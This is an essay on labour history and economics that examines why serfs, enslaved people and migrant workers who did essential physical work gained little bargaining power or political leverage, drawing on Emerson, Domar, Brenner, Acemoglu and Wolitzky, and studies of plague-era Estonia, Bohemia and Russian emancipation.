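# Essential but Powerless Workers: What Serfs, Enslaved People, Farm Labourers and Gulf Migrants Show About Physical Labour and Political Leverage

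## Being needed and having bargaining power

Whole economies have depended on the physical work of people who had almost no say in how they were governed. Serfs in medieval and early modern Europe, enslaved people on the plantations of the Americas and migrant workers in the Gulf states today are among the best-known cases. Such arrangements were common. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, reckon that force or the threat of force was central to most labour transactions throughout much of history. If all of these workers had stopped, the harvest, the sugar production or the building work would have stopped too, yet being indispensable seldom brought them good pay, and even more rarely a voice in making the laws. If AI systems take over most human mental work, a process called cognitive automation, many people may be left mainly with physical work that others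 still need. This history bears on whether they would have as little power.

### Necessity, bargaining power and political leverage

Much of the puzzle comes from using the word "power" for three different things. A group of workers has economic necessity when others cannot do without its combined work. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by refusing, or threatening to refuse, to cooperate. Political leverage is the ability to change laws or who governs, which is different from the ability to raise one's pay. Necessity belongs to the whole group, but employers usually hire one worker at a time. An employer who faces a single worker asking for more needs to know only whether somebody else will do the job for less.

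Adam Smith made part of this point in the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that in the long run a workman may be as necessary to his master as the master is to him, "but the necessity is not so immediate." According to Smith, a landlord or manufacturer who employed nobody could generally live for a year or two on what he already had, while many workmen could not last a week. Both sides lost when work stopped, but the employer could hold out longer.

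During the pandemic of 2020, governments had to decide which workers should carry on. According to *The Value of Essential Work* (2023), a report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, 80 per cent of the world's population lived in countries that required workplaces to close at the end of March 2020, while the people who produced and sold food, cleaned streets and transported goods kept leaving home to work. According to Prensa Latina's account of the same report, such key workers hold 52 per cent of all jobs, and 29 per cent of them earn less than two thirds of the average hourly wage. By that measure, a large minority of the workers whom governments had classed as essential were badly paid but most were not, so being essential seems to be a poor guide to pay in either direction.

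Workers win political leverage in a different place from economic bargaining power. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguishes the spheres of exchange (chiefly the labour market), production inside the firm, and politics, where people fight over what the state does. Unions typically act in the labour market, works councils inside firms, and parties in politics. Workers who are strong in one sphere may be weak in another. For example, a skilled migrant can earn a good wage in a country whose government may deport her, and a farm labourer with a vote can be very poor. Legal freedom, meaning the right to quit and move, is also distinct, since a worker can have that right but nowhere better to go.

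### Power as the other side's dependence

The easiest way to see why people can be needed without having power is through a short theory by the American sociologist Richard Emerson, set out in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson argued that power is a property of a relation between two parties, never of one party alone, so calling somebody powerful means nothing unless one says over whom. His central claim is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, allowing for what B would have to give up to do so.

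The equation applies to both the landlord and the labourer. The landlord's power over the labourer is the labourer's dependence on the landlord for a living, and the labourer's power is the landlord's dependence on that labourer for a crop. The landlord's dependence is determined by how badly the landlord wants the work done and how easily the labourer can be replaced. Economic necessity affects only the first of these, and the second can cancel its effect. A landlord may want the crop desperately and still depend very little on any one labourer, because others are available to do the work.

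Emerson made the same point by asking whether a baseball pitcher is valued more highly than a center fielder because his function matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He asked the same about physicists and plumbers, and suggested that scarcity plays the decisive part in how people come to rank such roles. The two experiments he reported dealt with conformity in groups and did not test this suggestion. He also left open the empirical question of exactly how people's desire for something combines with its availability. His theory can suggest where to look in the history of labour.

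Emerson's theory also predicts how the weaker party, B, can improve its position. B can want A's goods less or find them elsewhere. B can make A value the relationship more, for instance by giving A status. B can also join with others so that A has nobody else to turn to, and Emerson put Marx's call to the workers of the world in this category. He distinguished these changes from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values so that the demands hurt less but the imbalance remains. A quiet workforce is therefore weak evidence that relations on an estate were balanced.

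Wright distinguishes two kinds of worker power. Structural power comes from workers' place in the labour market or in production, as when a tight labour market makes them hard to replace or they work at a strategic point in a key industry. Associational power comes from acting together through unions, parties or similar bodies. Wright allows that the one may influence the other. A group can also have very little of either, as was usually the case for the workers in this history.

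### Five conditions for comparing cases

Five conditions, drawn from these accounts, make cases as far apart as a Russian estate and a Gulf building site comparable.

Replaceability is how easily an employer can fill one worker's place with another worker or a machine. It depends on how much skill the work takes and how many people could do it, including people who might come from elsewhere. Every worker on an estate can be replaceable even though the workforce as a whole is necessary, which is much of the reason essential workers can have little bargaining power.

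A worker's outside option is what they can get by leaving their present employer, such as a wage elsewhere, a plot to farm or a passage home. Emerson noted that other jobs make an employee less dependent if they cost little to reach, so distance and the cost of travel affect the value of the outside option.

Groups of similar size vary greatly in their ability to act together. Smith thought masters had the advantage here because they were fewer. Workers have to reach each other, trust each other and feed themselves while the work stops. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on Fernando Borretti's website, focuses almost entirely on this ability. It argues that medieval peasants had great material leverage because they grew all the food, but were too poor, dispersed and illiterate to coordinate and use it. In the essay's formula, a group has power if it commands either violence or work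 and can also coordinate. The formula is a useful starting point, but it leaves out how easily workers can be replaced, and it treats repression only as a barrier to coordination. The essay explains the weakness of Soviet citizens, who were literate and had fairly modern communications, by the state's success in stopping them from organising. But force can also be used against individual workers who are not trying to organise.

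Exposure to coercion is therefore a separate condition. Labour coercion is the use or threat of force or legal penalty to make people accept work they would otherwise refuse. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, employers have used guns and guards, confiscated identity documents, set up courts favourable to themselves, cultivated politicians for help in labour disputes, and hired paramilitaries and strikebreakers.

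The last condition is political standing, which covers the vote, citizenship and arms. A vote gives workers a peaceful way to change the rules under which they bargain. Citizenship matters because a government can deport non-citizens who strike. Armed workers can make revolt a serious threat, and a state that needs workers as soldiers may have to offer them something in return.

### A field with ten places

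A small example shows the effect of most of these conditions. *Ownership and the Production Function* (Shapley and Shubik, 1967) analyses models of this type, including one of a capitalist and landless peasants. In the example, a field has 10 places for workers. Each filled place yields 10 units of grain, an empty place yields nothing, and the landlord does no work. There are 12 workers, and a worker who leaves gets 2 units elsewhere.

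| Arrangement | Wage of a placed worker | All 12 workers together | Landlord or landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One landlord, workers compete singly | 2 | 24 | 80 |
| Two landlords, workers compete singly | 10 | 120 | 0 |
| One landlord, workers bargain as one body | 6 | 64 | 40 |
| One landlord, workers compete singly, penalty of 1.5 for leaving | 0.5 | 9 | 95 |

Suppose 12 workers compete individually for work with one landlord, who employs ten of them at a wage of 5. The other two earn 2 elsewhere and would each accept 4, so the landlord can replace someone and save 1. The dismissed worker then has reason to offer 3. With only two spare workers, this undercutting can continue until all twelve earn 2, the amount they could earn by leaving. The landlord then pays 20 in wages out of a harvest of 100 and keeps 80, although nothing grows without workers.

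A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare proves the simplest case of this result, in which two buyers want what one seller has and the seller takes the whole gain from trade. The landlord is in the seller's position, with places to fill instead of goods to sell. The proof requires a surplus on one side. It does not determine how one seller and one buyer would split the gain, or what wage a landlord with 10 places and exactly 10 workers would pay. That landlord would lose a full 10 units for each worker who refused. Without the two spare workers, the landlord can no longer be sure of paying only 2, and the wage could settle anywhere between 2 and 10.

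A rival employer would give the workers this power. Suppose a second landlord has an identical field, so that 12 workers face 20 places. At a wage of 7, a landlord with empty places would earn 3 on each extra worker and so offers the other landlord's workers slightly more. Both landlords gain from hiring or keeping workers at any wage below 10, so the bidding ends at 10, when one more worker adds nothing to profit. All 12 now have places, and they take the whole harvest of 120. They are no more necessary, skilled or organised than before. Smith described this mechanism too. He wrote that when workers are scarce, masters bid against one another and so break their "natural combination" against raising wages, though he also thought that masters were always in some tacit agreement not to raise them. If these two landlords agreed not to bid, the wage would drop back to 2 and they would share 96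 units between them.

The 12 workers facing the single landlord could also bargain as one body. If talks fail, they all leave and earn 24 units in total, and the landlord gets nothing. If talks succeed, ten of them produce 100 in the field and the two without places earn 4 in total elsewhere, which makes 104. Agreement is therefore worth 80 more than breakdown. *Network Bargaining* (2009), a paper on how connected parties divide wealth, observes that most theories of bargaining make each side's share depend on what it gains over its outside option. Dividing the gain equally gives the landlord 40 and raises the workers' total from 24 to 64. Since 4 of that is earned elsewhere, the landlord pays 60 in wages, or 6 per place. If the workers pool their earnings and share them equally, each gets about 5.3.

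Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, offers a measure that assumes no union and can help judge whether 64 fairly reflects what the workers contribute or is merely the gain from forming a cartel. The landlord and the 12 workers arrive in random order, each person is credited with what his or her arrival adds to the total, and the credits are averaged over all possible orders. A landlord who arrives after three workers adds 24, since each of the three now makes 8 more than by leaving. One who arrives after ten, eleven or twelve adds the full 80. Averaged over the 13 possible positions, the landlord is credited with about 46 of the gain of 80, which leaves the workers with about 58 units in all, or 4.8 each. By this measure, the competitive wage of 2 is less than half of a worker's average contribution, and the 64 units a united workforce would win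 are not far above 58.

Shapley's paper also shows how a group can remove its own surplus. Some traders each hold one right-hand glove, others each hold one left-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything. If there are eight right gloves and seven left ones, competition drives the price of a right glove to zero, even though every pair needs one. If two holders of right gloves agree to stay away, six right gloves face seven left ones and the advantage switches sides. One fewer pair is sold, but the threat to stay away is credible enough that it may raise the price of right gloves. In the field, three workers who stayed at home would likewise turn a surplus of two into a shortage of one. They would be hard to keep at home, because while the landlord pays 6 a place, a worker earning 2 outside gains by offering to work for 3. The agreement is likely to fail unless those working in the field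 share their wages with those who stay away.

Now suppose that the workers compete singly again and that anyone who refuses a place and leaves suffers a penalty worth 1.5, such as a beating, a fine or the loss of possessions. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who refuses gets the outside option minus the punishment, here 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The landlord therefore needs to offer each worker only 0.5, and keeps 95, less the cost of the guards. The harvest is still 100, so the penalty has moved 15 units from the ten workers to the landlord without producing anything. The two workers whom the landlord does not want still get 2, so they are now better off than the ten in the field. The landlord now relies on fear, whereas competition among workers used to be enough.

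A penalty also weakens workers who have other advantages. If the landlord can punish all 12 for leaving together, they get only 6 in total when bargaining breaks down, and splitting the gain from agreement equally then gives them 55 instead of 64. With two landlords, a penalty for switching between them lets each pay 8.5 rather than 10.

### What the field leaves out

The example simplifies real bargaining in several ways. It fixes the number of workers, whereas in practice employers can bring in more or buy a machine. Its workers are identical, so none of them has the strategic position that Wright describes. The equal division assumes that both sides can wait equally long, which Smith's workmen could not. If hunger forced the united workers to accept a quarter of the gain, they would get 44 units instead of 64. The size of the harvest is also fixed, so the union can only change how it is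 divided. Wright argues that once organised workers' strength passes a certain threshold, they can also increase the total, for example by cooperating over training and accepting new technology, so owners may gain too.

The example's largest omission is political power. It takes as given that one person owns all ten places, and it treats whether workers may combine and whether they are punished for leaving as fixed rules, though somebody made each of them. Smith observed that in his day Parliament had passed many acts against combining to raise the price of work and none against combining to lower it. Under such laws the workers cannot get the 64 units, however much they trust one another. In the example, permission to combine is worth 40 units to the workers, and abolishing the penalty for leaving is worth 15. These gains come entirely from the landlord, who therefore has an equal interest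 in preventing either change.

A high wage does not give workers political power either. If only landowners sit in parliament, the two landlords whose bidding raised the wage to 10 can use the law to forbid workers to change employer or to fix the wage at 2. They have a strong reason to try, because the bidding costs them 96 units a harvest.

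## Serfs after plague in England and eastern Europe, 1348 to 1732

The Black Death, which crossed Europe between 1346 and 1353, killed so many labourers in England that employers began to outbid one another for workers. In June 1349, about a year after the plague reached the country, the king's council tried to return wages to their old level by law, but largely failed. Over the next century and a half, English workers won much better pay and most English serfs became free. Labour was also scarce at various times in much of eastern Europe, but lords there took more unpaid work from peasants and stopped them from leaving. Economists and historians still disagree about why shortage helped one group and hurt the other.

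### What serfs owed and could not do

A serf held land from a lord partly in return for unpaid work, known as corvée. Unlike most slaves, serfs farmed plots of their own and normally stayed with the land when it changed hands, but they inherited their unfree status and could not leave without the lord's permission.

English law called serfs villeins, and around 1300 they made up roughly half of the rural population. A villein with a full-sized holding might owe two or three days' work a week on the lord's fields and extra days at harvest, though many had already exchanged some of this work for money payments. A villein paid the lord when his daughter married, and his heirs gave up their best animal when he died. The king's courts would not hear his complaints about the land he held, so the lord's court usually made the final decision.

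Serfs in eastern Europe came to owe more labour. Raster (2023) reports in *Contagious coercion* that Estonian households at first owed about two days a week, but between the fourteenth and the seventeenth century they lost the right to own land and to move, and the number of days rose. On some days the household had to send a draft animal as well as a worker. Serfs had most reason to resent the "help days" at harvest, when they brought in the lord's grain while their own stood in the field. Klein and Ogilvie (2017) write in *Was Domar Right?* that Bohemian lords also controlled marriage, inheritance and the setting up of new households. Bohemian serfs needed their lord's consent even to move to a town on the same estate, and those who ran away exposed their families to retaliation.

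### Plague and wage laws in England

The plague reached the south coast of England in the summer of 1348 and had spread across the country by 1350. There was no census, so historians estimate the deaths from manor and clergy records. Their estimates range from about a third to well over half of a population of perhaps five million, and many now favour a figure near half. Further outbreaks from 1361 prevented a recovery, and England probably still had fewer than three million people in 1500.

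Each worker who survived the plague was much harder to replace, although workers were no more necessary than before. Lords also had empty holdings to fill, so a labourer without land, or a villein with a bad plot, now had somewhere else to go.

The Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 targeted both advantages. Able-bodied people under sixty without land or a trade to live from had to accept work from whoever required it, at the wages customary in 1346 or a few years earlier. Those who left before their term ended faced prison. In 1351 Parliament added the Statute of Labourers, which set rates for each job, such as a penny a day for haymaking, two or three pence for reaping in August and three pence for a master carpenter. Workers could not leave their village in summer if there was work for them there. These laws used penalties to coerce free labourers as well as serfs.

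Special justices enforced the laws, fining thousands of people in Essex in 1352 alone, and they pursued workers far more often than the employers who overpaid them. This probably slowed the rise in wages but could not stop it, because an employer with a crop standing in the field gained by paying more than the legal rate, often in food or under another name, and the landowners who sat as justices needed workers themselves. The agreement among masters that Adam Smith described was hard to keep even with a statute behind it.

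Prices rose too, so for a generation the higher wages bought little more than before. Real wages, or what a day's pay could buy, rose clearly from the later 1370s, when grain became cheap. Unskilled building workers earned somewhat less than two pence a day before the plague, about three by the 1370s, and four for much of the fifteenth century. By the middle of that century, a day's pay bought roughly twice as much as it had a century earlier.

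### The revolt of 1381

Peasants also acted together. In 1376 and 1377 dozens of villages in southern England bought official extracts from Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, hoping to prove that ancient privileges released them from labour services. Many stopped working for their lords, and Parliament responded with a law against them.

The larger rising of 1381, usually called the Peasants' Revolt, began over Parliament's poll tax of a shilling a head, the third poll tax in four years. At the end of May, villagers in Essex drove off the men sent to collect it, and people in Kent rose soon afterwards. On 13 June the rebels entered London, where some townspeople joined them. Many leaders were village officers and fairly prosperous tenants. Across the south-east, crowds burned the manorial rolls, which recorded who was a serf and what he owed.

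Richard II, who was fourteen, met the rebels at Mile End on 14 June. They asked him to abolish serfdom, fix rents at fourpence an acre and require that all labour for others be freely agreed. Richard consented, and his clerks began writing charters of freedom. On the same day rebels killed the chancellor and the treasurer. At Smithfield on 15 June their leader, Wat Tyler, asked for much more, including an end to all lordship except the king's and the division of church property. The mayor of London and the king's men killed him during the meeting, and the crowd dispersed.

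Richard cancelled the charters in July, royal judges had rebels hanged in several counties, and in November a parliament of landowners and townsmen confirmed that the serfs would stay serfs. The rebels won an end to poll taxes of this kind for the rest of the century, but none of the legal changes they had demanded at Mile End.

### Freedom without a vote

English serfdom disappeared manor by manor. Villeins walked away, and lords with empty holdings seldom asked where a new tenant came from. A lord who insisted on labour services risked losing the tenant, so many lords accepted money rents instead. Many also leased out the fields that serfs had once worked for them. The manor court entered the new terms on its roll and the tenant kept a copy, so this kind of holding became known as copyhold. By 1500 few people in England were still personally unfree. Parliament never abolished the status,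 and in the 1570s Elizabeth I was still selling freedom to the last villeins on royal land.

Historians disagree about how much the revolt of 1381 hastened the decline of serfdom. Lords had reason to fear another revolt, but serfdom also declined in counties that had stayed quiet, which suggests that the main cause was villeins' ability to leave for another landholder. To do so, a villein needed only one landholder who was short of people, and he didn't have to persuade his neighbours to join him or win over a parliament.

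Peters (2010), in *Labor Markets After the Black Death*, credits the plague with giving the average western European new political as well as economic rights. New political rights are hard to find among former serfs in England. A law of 1430 restricted the vote in county elections to people with freehold land worth forty shillings a year, on the ground that too many people of small means had been taking part. Copyhold land, whatever its value, did not qualify its holder to vote in these elections until 1832. The vote therefore narrowed in decades when labourers' pay was close to its medieval peak. Villagers did have a local role as constables and jurors, and from the late fifteenth century the royal courts began to protect copyholders against their lords.

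Their higher pay did not last either. When the population grew again in the sixteenth century, labourers became easy to replace. By about 1600 a day's wage bought perhaps half of what it had bought at the peak, though labourers kept their legal freedom.

### Serfdom tightens in the east

Historians call the eastern development the "second serfdom". It began at different times in different places, mostly long after 1350. Klein and Ogilvie date its start in Bohemia to about 1500, when lords began to demand labour from previously exempt groups and to use it in brewing, glassmaking and ironworking as well as on farms. Serfdom there intensified after the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which had emptied many villages. Russian peasants were free to move before 1550 but were serfs a century later, and remained so until the tsar emancipated them in 1861.

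The economist Evsey Domar based his explanation on the Russian case. *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), a working paper later published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), began from the work of the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. From the later fifteenth century the rulers of Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. They could not pay their soldiers out of taxes, so they gave the soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants on it. But Moscow's conquests had opened up good land along the Volga, and peasants were leaving for it. The soldiers had too few peasants to work their estates, and richer landowners lured away some of those who remained.

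Domar reduced this to a simple argument. Suppose that good land is free and a family farming it can grow 10 sacks of grain. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 10, so the landowner gains nothing by hiring workers. Even if landowners legally own all the land, they gain little as long as peasants can move, because land is so plentiful and people so scarce that owners will bid wages up until the surplus is nearly gone. If peasants lose the right to move, the bidding ends, and a lord can take 6 sacks from a family that can survive on the other 4. Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously".

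On this view, lords have a motive to coerce scarce workers, who would otherwise be expensive. By the same reasoning, where people are plentiful and land is short, wages fall to subsistence anyway and a lord gains nothing by owning people, so serfs "become free provided they stay poor". Domar thought that this fitted western Europe before the plague, when the population was growing and serfdom was declining. The English historian Michael Postan had interpreted the same period in the opposite way. In Klein and Ogilvie's summary, he argued that population growth in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries tightened English serfdom because peasants had nowhere else to go, and that the plague loosened it because they could then take empty farms or find work in towns.

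Domar acknowledged that a motive for serfdom is not enough, since without government help free land produces free farmers, as it did in the American North. He treated political decisions as an outside factor that he could not explain, and he conceded that his hypothesis was of little value for England after 1348. For England he looked instead to political differences among landowners. The plague probably hit some estates much harder than others, so the lords who had lost most wanted peasants to be able to move, while those who had lost least did not. Great magnates could protect their own interests, and Domar cited Postan's suggestion that the main pressure for the labour laws of Richard II's reign probably came from smaller landowners. He thought the laws somewhat half-hearted. In Russia the balance shifted towards restricting movement, because Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars after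 1598 broke the magnates who had gained from peasants' freedom to move.

### Brenner's objection

The historian Robert Brenner attacked all explanations of this kind in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976). He pointed out that population fell in both western and eastern Europe, but serfdom declined in the west and intensified in the east, so the fall in population could not explain either result. He argued that the outcome depended on class struggle, meaning how far peasants and lords could each organise and whose side the state took.

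The objection is strong against the view that scarcity is sufficient by itself, but Domar had already given up that view. The objection is also weakened by the fact that the shortages were not really the same. Raster notes that it is unclear whether the Black Death reached Estonia at all. In his working paper, Domar attributes the Russian shortage to conquest and migration in the sixteenth century, although later writers often credit him with the thesis that the Black Death caused the second serfdom. Brenner's comparison still leaves open what determines whether a shortage of workers increases or reduces coercion.

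### A model in which scarcity can do either

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model gives an answer. The example of the field with ten places used one part of it, the rule that a worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is the outside option and g is the punishment. In that example, the punishment was fixed and effort did not vary. In the full model, the lord decides how much coercion to pay for, and the serf decides how hard to work.

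In the model, the lord starts with a serf already on the estate, so he does not have to attract one. He chooses a level of coercion g, which costs him ηχ(g). The function χ makes each extra unit of coercion cost more than the last, and η is the general cost of coercion, which depends largely on what the law allows. The lord also announces what he will pay or inflict after a good crop and after a bad one. The serf then either runs away, for a payoff of ū − g, or stays and chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of a good crop. The serf has no savings, so the lord cannot fine him. The lord pays a wage only after a good crop, because paying after a bad one would weaken the serf's reason to work.

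One more unit of coercion makes running away one unit worse, so the lord can cut the wage for a good crop by one unit and the serf will still stay. He pays that wage with probability a, so he saves a on average. The extra unit costs him ηχ′(g), where χ′ is the slope of χ. He therefore adds coercion until a = ηχ′(g). This holds in the usual case, where a bad crop brings some punishment. A lord who wants more effort will therefore also coerce more, because he expects to pay the wage more often and so gains more from lowering it.

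With χ(g) = g²/2 the slope is g, and the rule becomes g = a/η. If η is 0.5, a lord who induces an effort of 0.5 chooses coercion of 1, and one who induces 0.8 chooses 1.6. In the second case coercion saves the lord 1.28 in expected wages and costs him 0.64, so he is 0.64 better off. The serf is 1.6 worse off than under the outside option. In the model coercion always destroys more than it transfers, and the lord gains from it only because he does not bear the serf's loss.

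To work out the effort as well, suppose effort a costs the serf −ln(1 − a), which is small at first and grows without limit as success becomes certain. The lord's best choice of effort then satisfies 1/(1 − a) − ln(1 − a) − 2a = V − ū, where V is the value of a successful crop and ū is the serf's outside option. That choice depends only on the gap between V and ū.

| Case | Value of a good crop (V) | Outside option (ū) | Effort (a) | Coercion (g) | Wage after a good crop | Serf's payoff (ū − g) |
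|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 7 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| Shortage, grain dearer, nowhere to go | 9 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 3.2 | 0.29 |
| Shortage, towns and other farms hiring | 7.5 | 3 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 4.0 | 1.44 |

In the second row, having fewer workers reduces the grain supply and raises its price, so each successful crop is worth more to the lord. He wants more effort and coerces more to get it cheaply. The serf earns a higher wage but is worse off, because he works harder and running away is riskier, so his pay is a poor guide to his condition. In the third row, the crop also gains value, but the outside option gains more. The lord settles for less effort and coerces a little less, and the serf's gain is slightly larger than the improvement in his outside option.

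Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, across a whole economy, a small fall in the number of workers raises coercion if it adds more to the value of a successful crop than to what workers can get elsewhere, and lowers coercion if the reverse is true. They suggest that the plague lowered coercion in western Europe because it did more to improve what workers could get elsewhere. In the east, population fell while western buyers wanted eastern grain, and the towns were too few and too weak to take in many runaways.

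A serf's outside option also depends on what other lords do. In the model, a runaway ends up with another coercive lord with probability γ and otherwise reaches free employment. If γ is one half, each unit of coercion that other lords use reduces the value of running away by one unit. Lords who hunt down one another's serfs raise γ, so harsh treatment on one estate makes harsh treatment easier on others.

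The model assumes that lords never compete for serfs, which was true by law in Bohemia but not in England after 1349. It also assumes that employers can pay for coercion, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that a full account would have to explain when employers can use the state for this purpose. Brenner's argument still holds here, since the cost of coercion and the chance of recapture both depend on who controls the courts and the law. The English statutes were meant to change both in the employers' favour, but they were not enforced reliably enough to succeed.

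### Three plagues in Estonia

Raster's study comes closest to a natural experiment on the question. Estonia's lords were Baltic Germans, descendants of medieval crusaders, who made up 3 to 4 per cent of the population in the late seventeenth century and kept control of local government under Swedish and Russian rule. Three plagues struck their estates, in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. After the first, the population fell by an estimated 44 per cent, from 135,000 to 75,000. The last cut it by about 57 per cent, from 400,000 to 170,000.

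Deaths in 1710–12 varied enormously between neighbouring manors, from none to every serf. Raster found that within a county none of the features tested, such as density, distance to roads, earlier labour dues or soil, predicted the share of deaths. If the plague struck manors more or less at random, any later difference in labour dues between hard-hit and lightly hit manors should come from the deaths.

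The dues are unusually well recorded because Swedish and later Russian authorities required registers, called *Wackenbücher*, of what each household owed. Raster divides the days of corvée a household owed each week by its land in haken, a unit of about six hectares of suitable land. In 1732 the average was 27.5 days a week per haken. Households held less than one haken, often a quarter or a half, so at that rate a household with a quarter owed nearly seven working days a week. Serfs with land often hired landless serfs to help do this work.

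| Plague | Manors | Extra days per haken per week for one unit of scarcity | Standard error | Average days per haken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1605–6 | 99 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| 1657 | 240 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
| 1710–12 | 460 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| 1710–12, using recorded deaths | 391 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 26.9 |

All four estimates are positive, so scarcity was associated with more coercion in each case. Raster's printed formula defines scarcity as the fall in a manor's population divided by its later population, so a manor that shrinks from 100 people to 50 scores 1. By that formula, a halving of the population after the last plague was associated with 4.3 more days per haken per week, about a sixth of the average. If the calculations instead divided by the earlier population, as is usual for a growth rate, a halving would be associated with only about 2.2 more days.

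The estimate of 9.4 days is meant to correct for people who moved in or were born after the plague. It uses recorded deaths to isolate the population loss caused by the plague. It is much less precise than the simpler estimate, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.5 to 18 days, compared with roughly 3.4 to 5.2. The direction of the effect for 1710–12 is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

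Two features of the data suggest that plague only partly explains the rise in labour obligations. The average manor in the records owed 7 days per haken in 1638 and 24 in 1688. The registers do not cover the same manors in both years, but this increase is far larger than any effect shown in the table for the plague of 1657. The data also measure work owed per unit of land, which can rise without each person working longer if families hold less land than before.

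Raster attributes the result to serfs' lack of outside options. Lords controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways, and serfs' language and origin made them easy to recognise. The plague had also hit the towns about as hard as the countryside. This explanation is plausible, and the abstract reports that a lack of outside options strengthened the effect, but the tables in the 2023 version contain no estimate comparing manors with better and worse alternatives. Economists have tested the role of outside options more directly among freed workers in the Caribbean.

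The lords' own assembly abolished serfdom in 1816–19. The results also suggest that the right to leave helped peasants, but not very much while the same small group of lords owned everywhere they could go. Former serfs could now move if they registered with the police, and those who did went on average to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of labour per haken per week. But lords still owned nearly all the land and could demand labour as rent until the middle of the century, and historians generally find that living standards fell in the first decades of freedom.

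### Bohemian villages in 1757

Klein and Ogilvie asked a similar question with a different design, using a tax register that the Habsburg government completed in 1757 to compare 11,349 villages across Bohemia, the western part of today's Czech Republic. An average village had 13 or 14 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week. Many serfs also had to bring draft animals, and converting the animals' work into human labour brought the total to 321 days a week.

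Villages with more land per household, where labour was scarcer, owed more labour. In about three-quarters of villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with 2 to 3.4 per cent more days of human labour. When animal labour was included, the increase was between 5 and 10 per cent in most villages. The effect faded where people were very scarce, which Klein and Ogilvie suggest was because families there needed nearly all their labour to stay alive. Lords had also been lenient in the emptiest villages just after the Thirty Years War.

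This study compares villages at a single date, without the random variation a plague might have created, so it depends on the claim that heavy dues did not themselves change how much land each family had. Klein and Ogilvie argue that they could not, because custom fixed the size of farms and serfs could rarely leave. The rules that held serfs in place make the comparison credible, but they also limit what it can show. Every village in the sample was under the same laws, as was nearly every manor in Raster's, so both studies measure the effect of scarcity where lords already have the power to coerce, and neither can show why English lords lost that power.

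Klein and Ogilvie found no sign that Bohemian villages near large towns owed less labour, as they should have if towns gave serfs an outside option. Many Bohemian towns stood on lords' estates, and their inhabitants were also subject to a form of serfdom. Royal towns were free of it but were hard for a serf to reach legally. The state also forbade lords to compete for serfs by asking for less work, the kind of competition that English villeins had used.

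In 1,845 of the Bohemian villages, about 16 per cent, serfs owed no labour dues, although they still paid other dues and could not move freely. Most of these villages had received the exemption when they were founded, usually in the Middle Ages, and kept it for centuries while lords elsewhere raised their demands. Lawsuits, appeals and sometimes revolt were far more effective against a new kind of obligation than against another day added to an old one.

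## Russian serfs, revolt and representation, 1796 to 1864

Protest sometimes kept Bohemian lords from imposing new dues, but it gave peasants no part in government. Russian peasants gained one after Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs on private estates in 1861. In 1864 he created elected local assemblies, each called a zemstvo (plural zemstva), with seats reserved for peasants. Both the peasants' share of seats and the amount of earlier unrest varied by district. Comparing districts is therefore a fairly direct test of whether serfs, who did vital work and often revolted, gained political leverage by revolting.

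### Serfs and state peasants

Just before emancipation, more than 20 million people were serfs, over a third of the population of European Russia and slightly more than half of its peasants. Most other peasants lived on state land and paid rent to the government. These state peasants usually had more land than serfs and, after reforms in 1837–41, greater rights to own property and take up other occupations.

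According to Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen's *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), most serfs on rich soil, as in the black-earth provinces of Ukraine, owed the landowner labour (corvée), while most in the less fertile north, where many also worked in crafts and trade, paid him in money or goods (quitrent). The landowner was also policeman and judge, and could flog serfs, imprison them, exile them to Siberia or sell them, with or without land. The usual justification for serfdom was that nobles in turn had to serve the tsar, but serfdom continued after the nobles' duty ended in 1762.

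The tsars had reason to fear both serfs and nobles. The Pugachev Rebellion of 1773–75 devastated whole regions, and smaller revolts continued through the reigns that followed. Paul I, who took the throne in 1796, died in a palace coup in 1801, partly because his decrees on serfdom had angered the nobility. Defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 made reform more urgent. Conscription had provoked unrest, and false rumours had spread that serfs who joined the militia would become free. In 1856 Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below.

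### The terms of 1861

Officials and nobles argued for years over the terms, and serfs had no place on the committees. Liberal officials wanted to give the serfs land, which defenders of serfdom opposed. Alexander rejected emancipation without land, the kind Baltic lords had carried out in 1816–19, but could not impose the liberals' plan either, so the result was a compromise.

Serfs became personally free at once and gained the right to buy their houses and gardens. Their fields remained the landowner's property, although many serfs regarded them as already theirs. The landowner and the peasants could agree that the peasants would receive a quarter of the maximum plot for free. Otherwise, the landowner could either sell them the land or keep it and let them use it in return for dues. If he sold, the state paid him and recovered the money from the peasants over 49 years. If he kept it, corvée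 fell substantially but quitrent stayed roughly the same.

Officials based the redemption price on the old dues rather than the land's market value. They treated the yearly quitrent as a 6 per cent return, so a serf who had paid 9 roubles a year faced a price of 150 roubles. The state typically advanced 80 per cent of this, or 120 roubles, and the peasant repaid 7.20 roubles a year, about 353 roubles in all. On poor soil, where part of the quitrent had come from crafts or trade, former serfs were in effect paying for their own earning power as well as the land.

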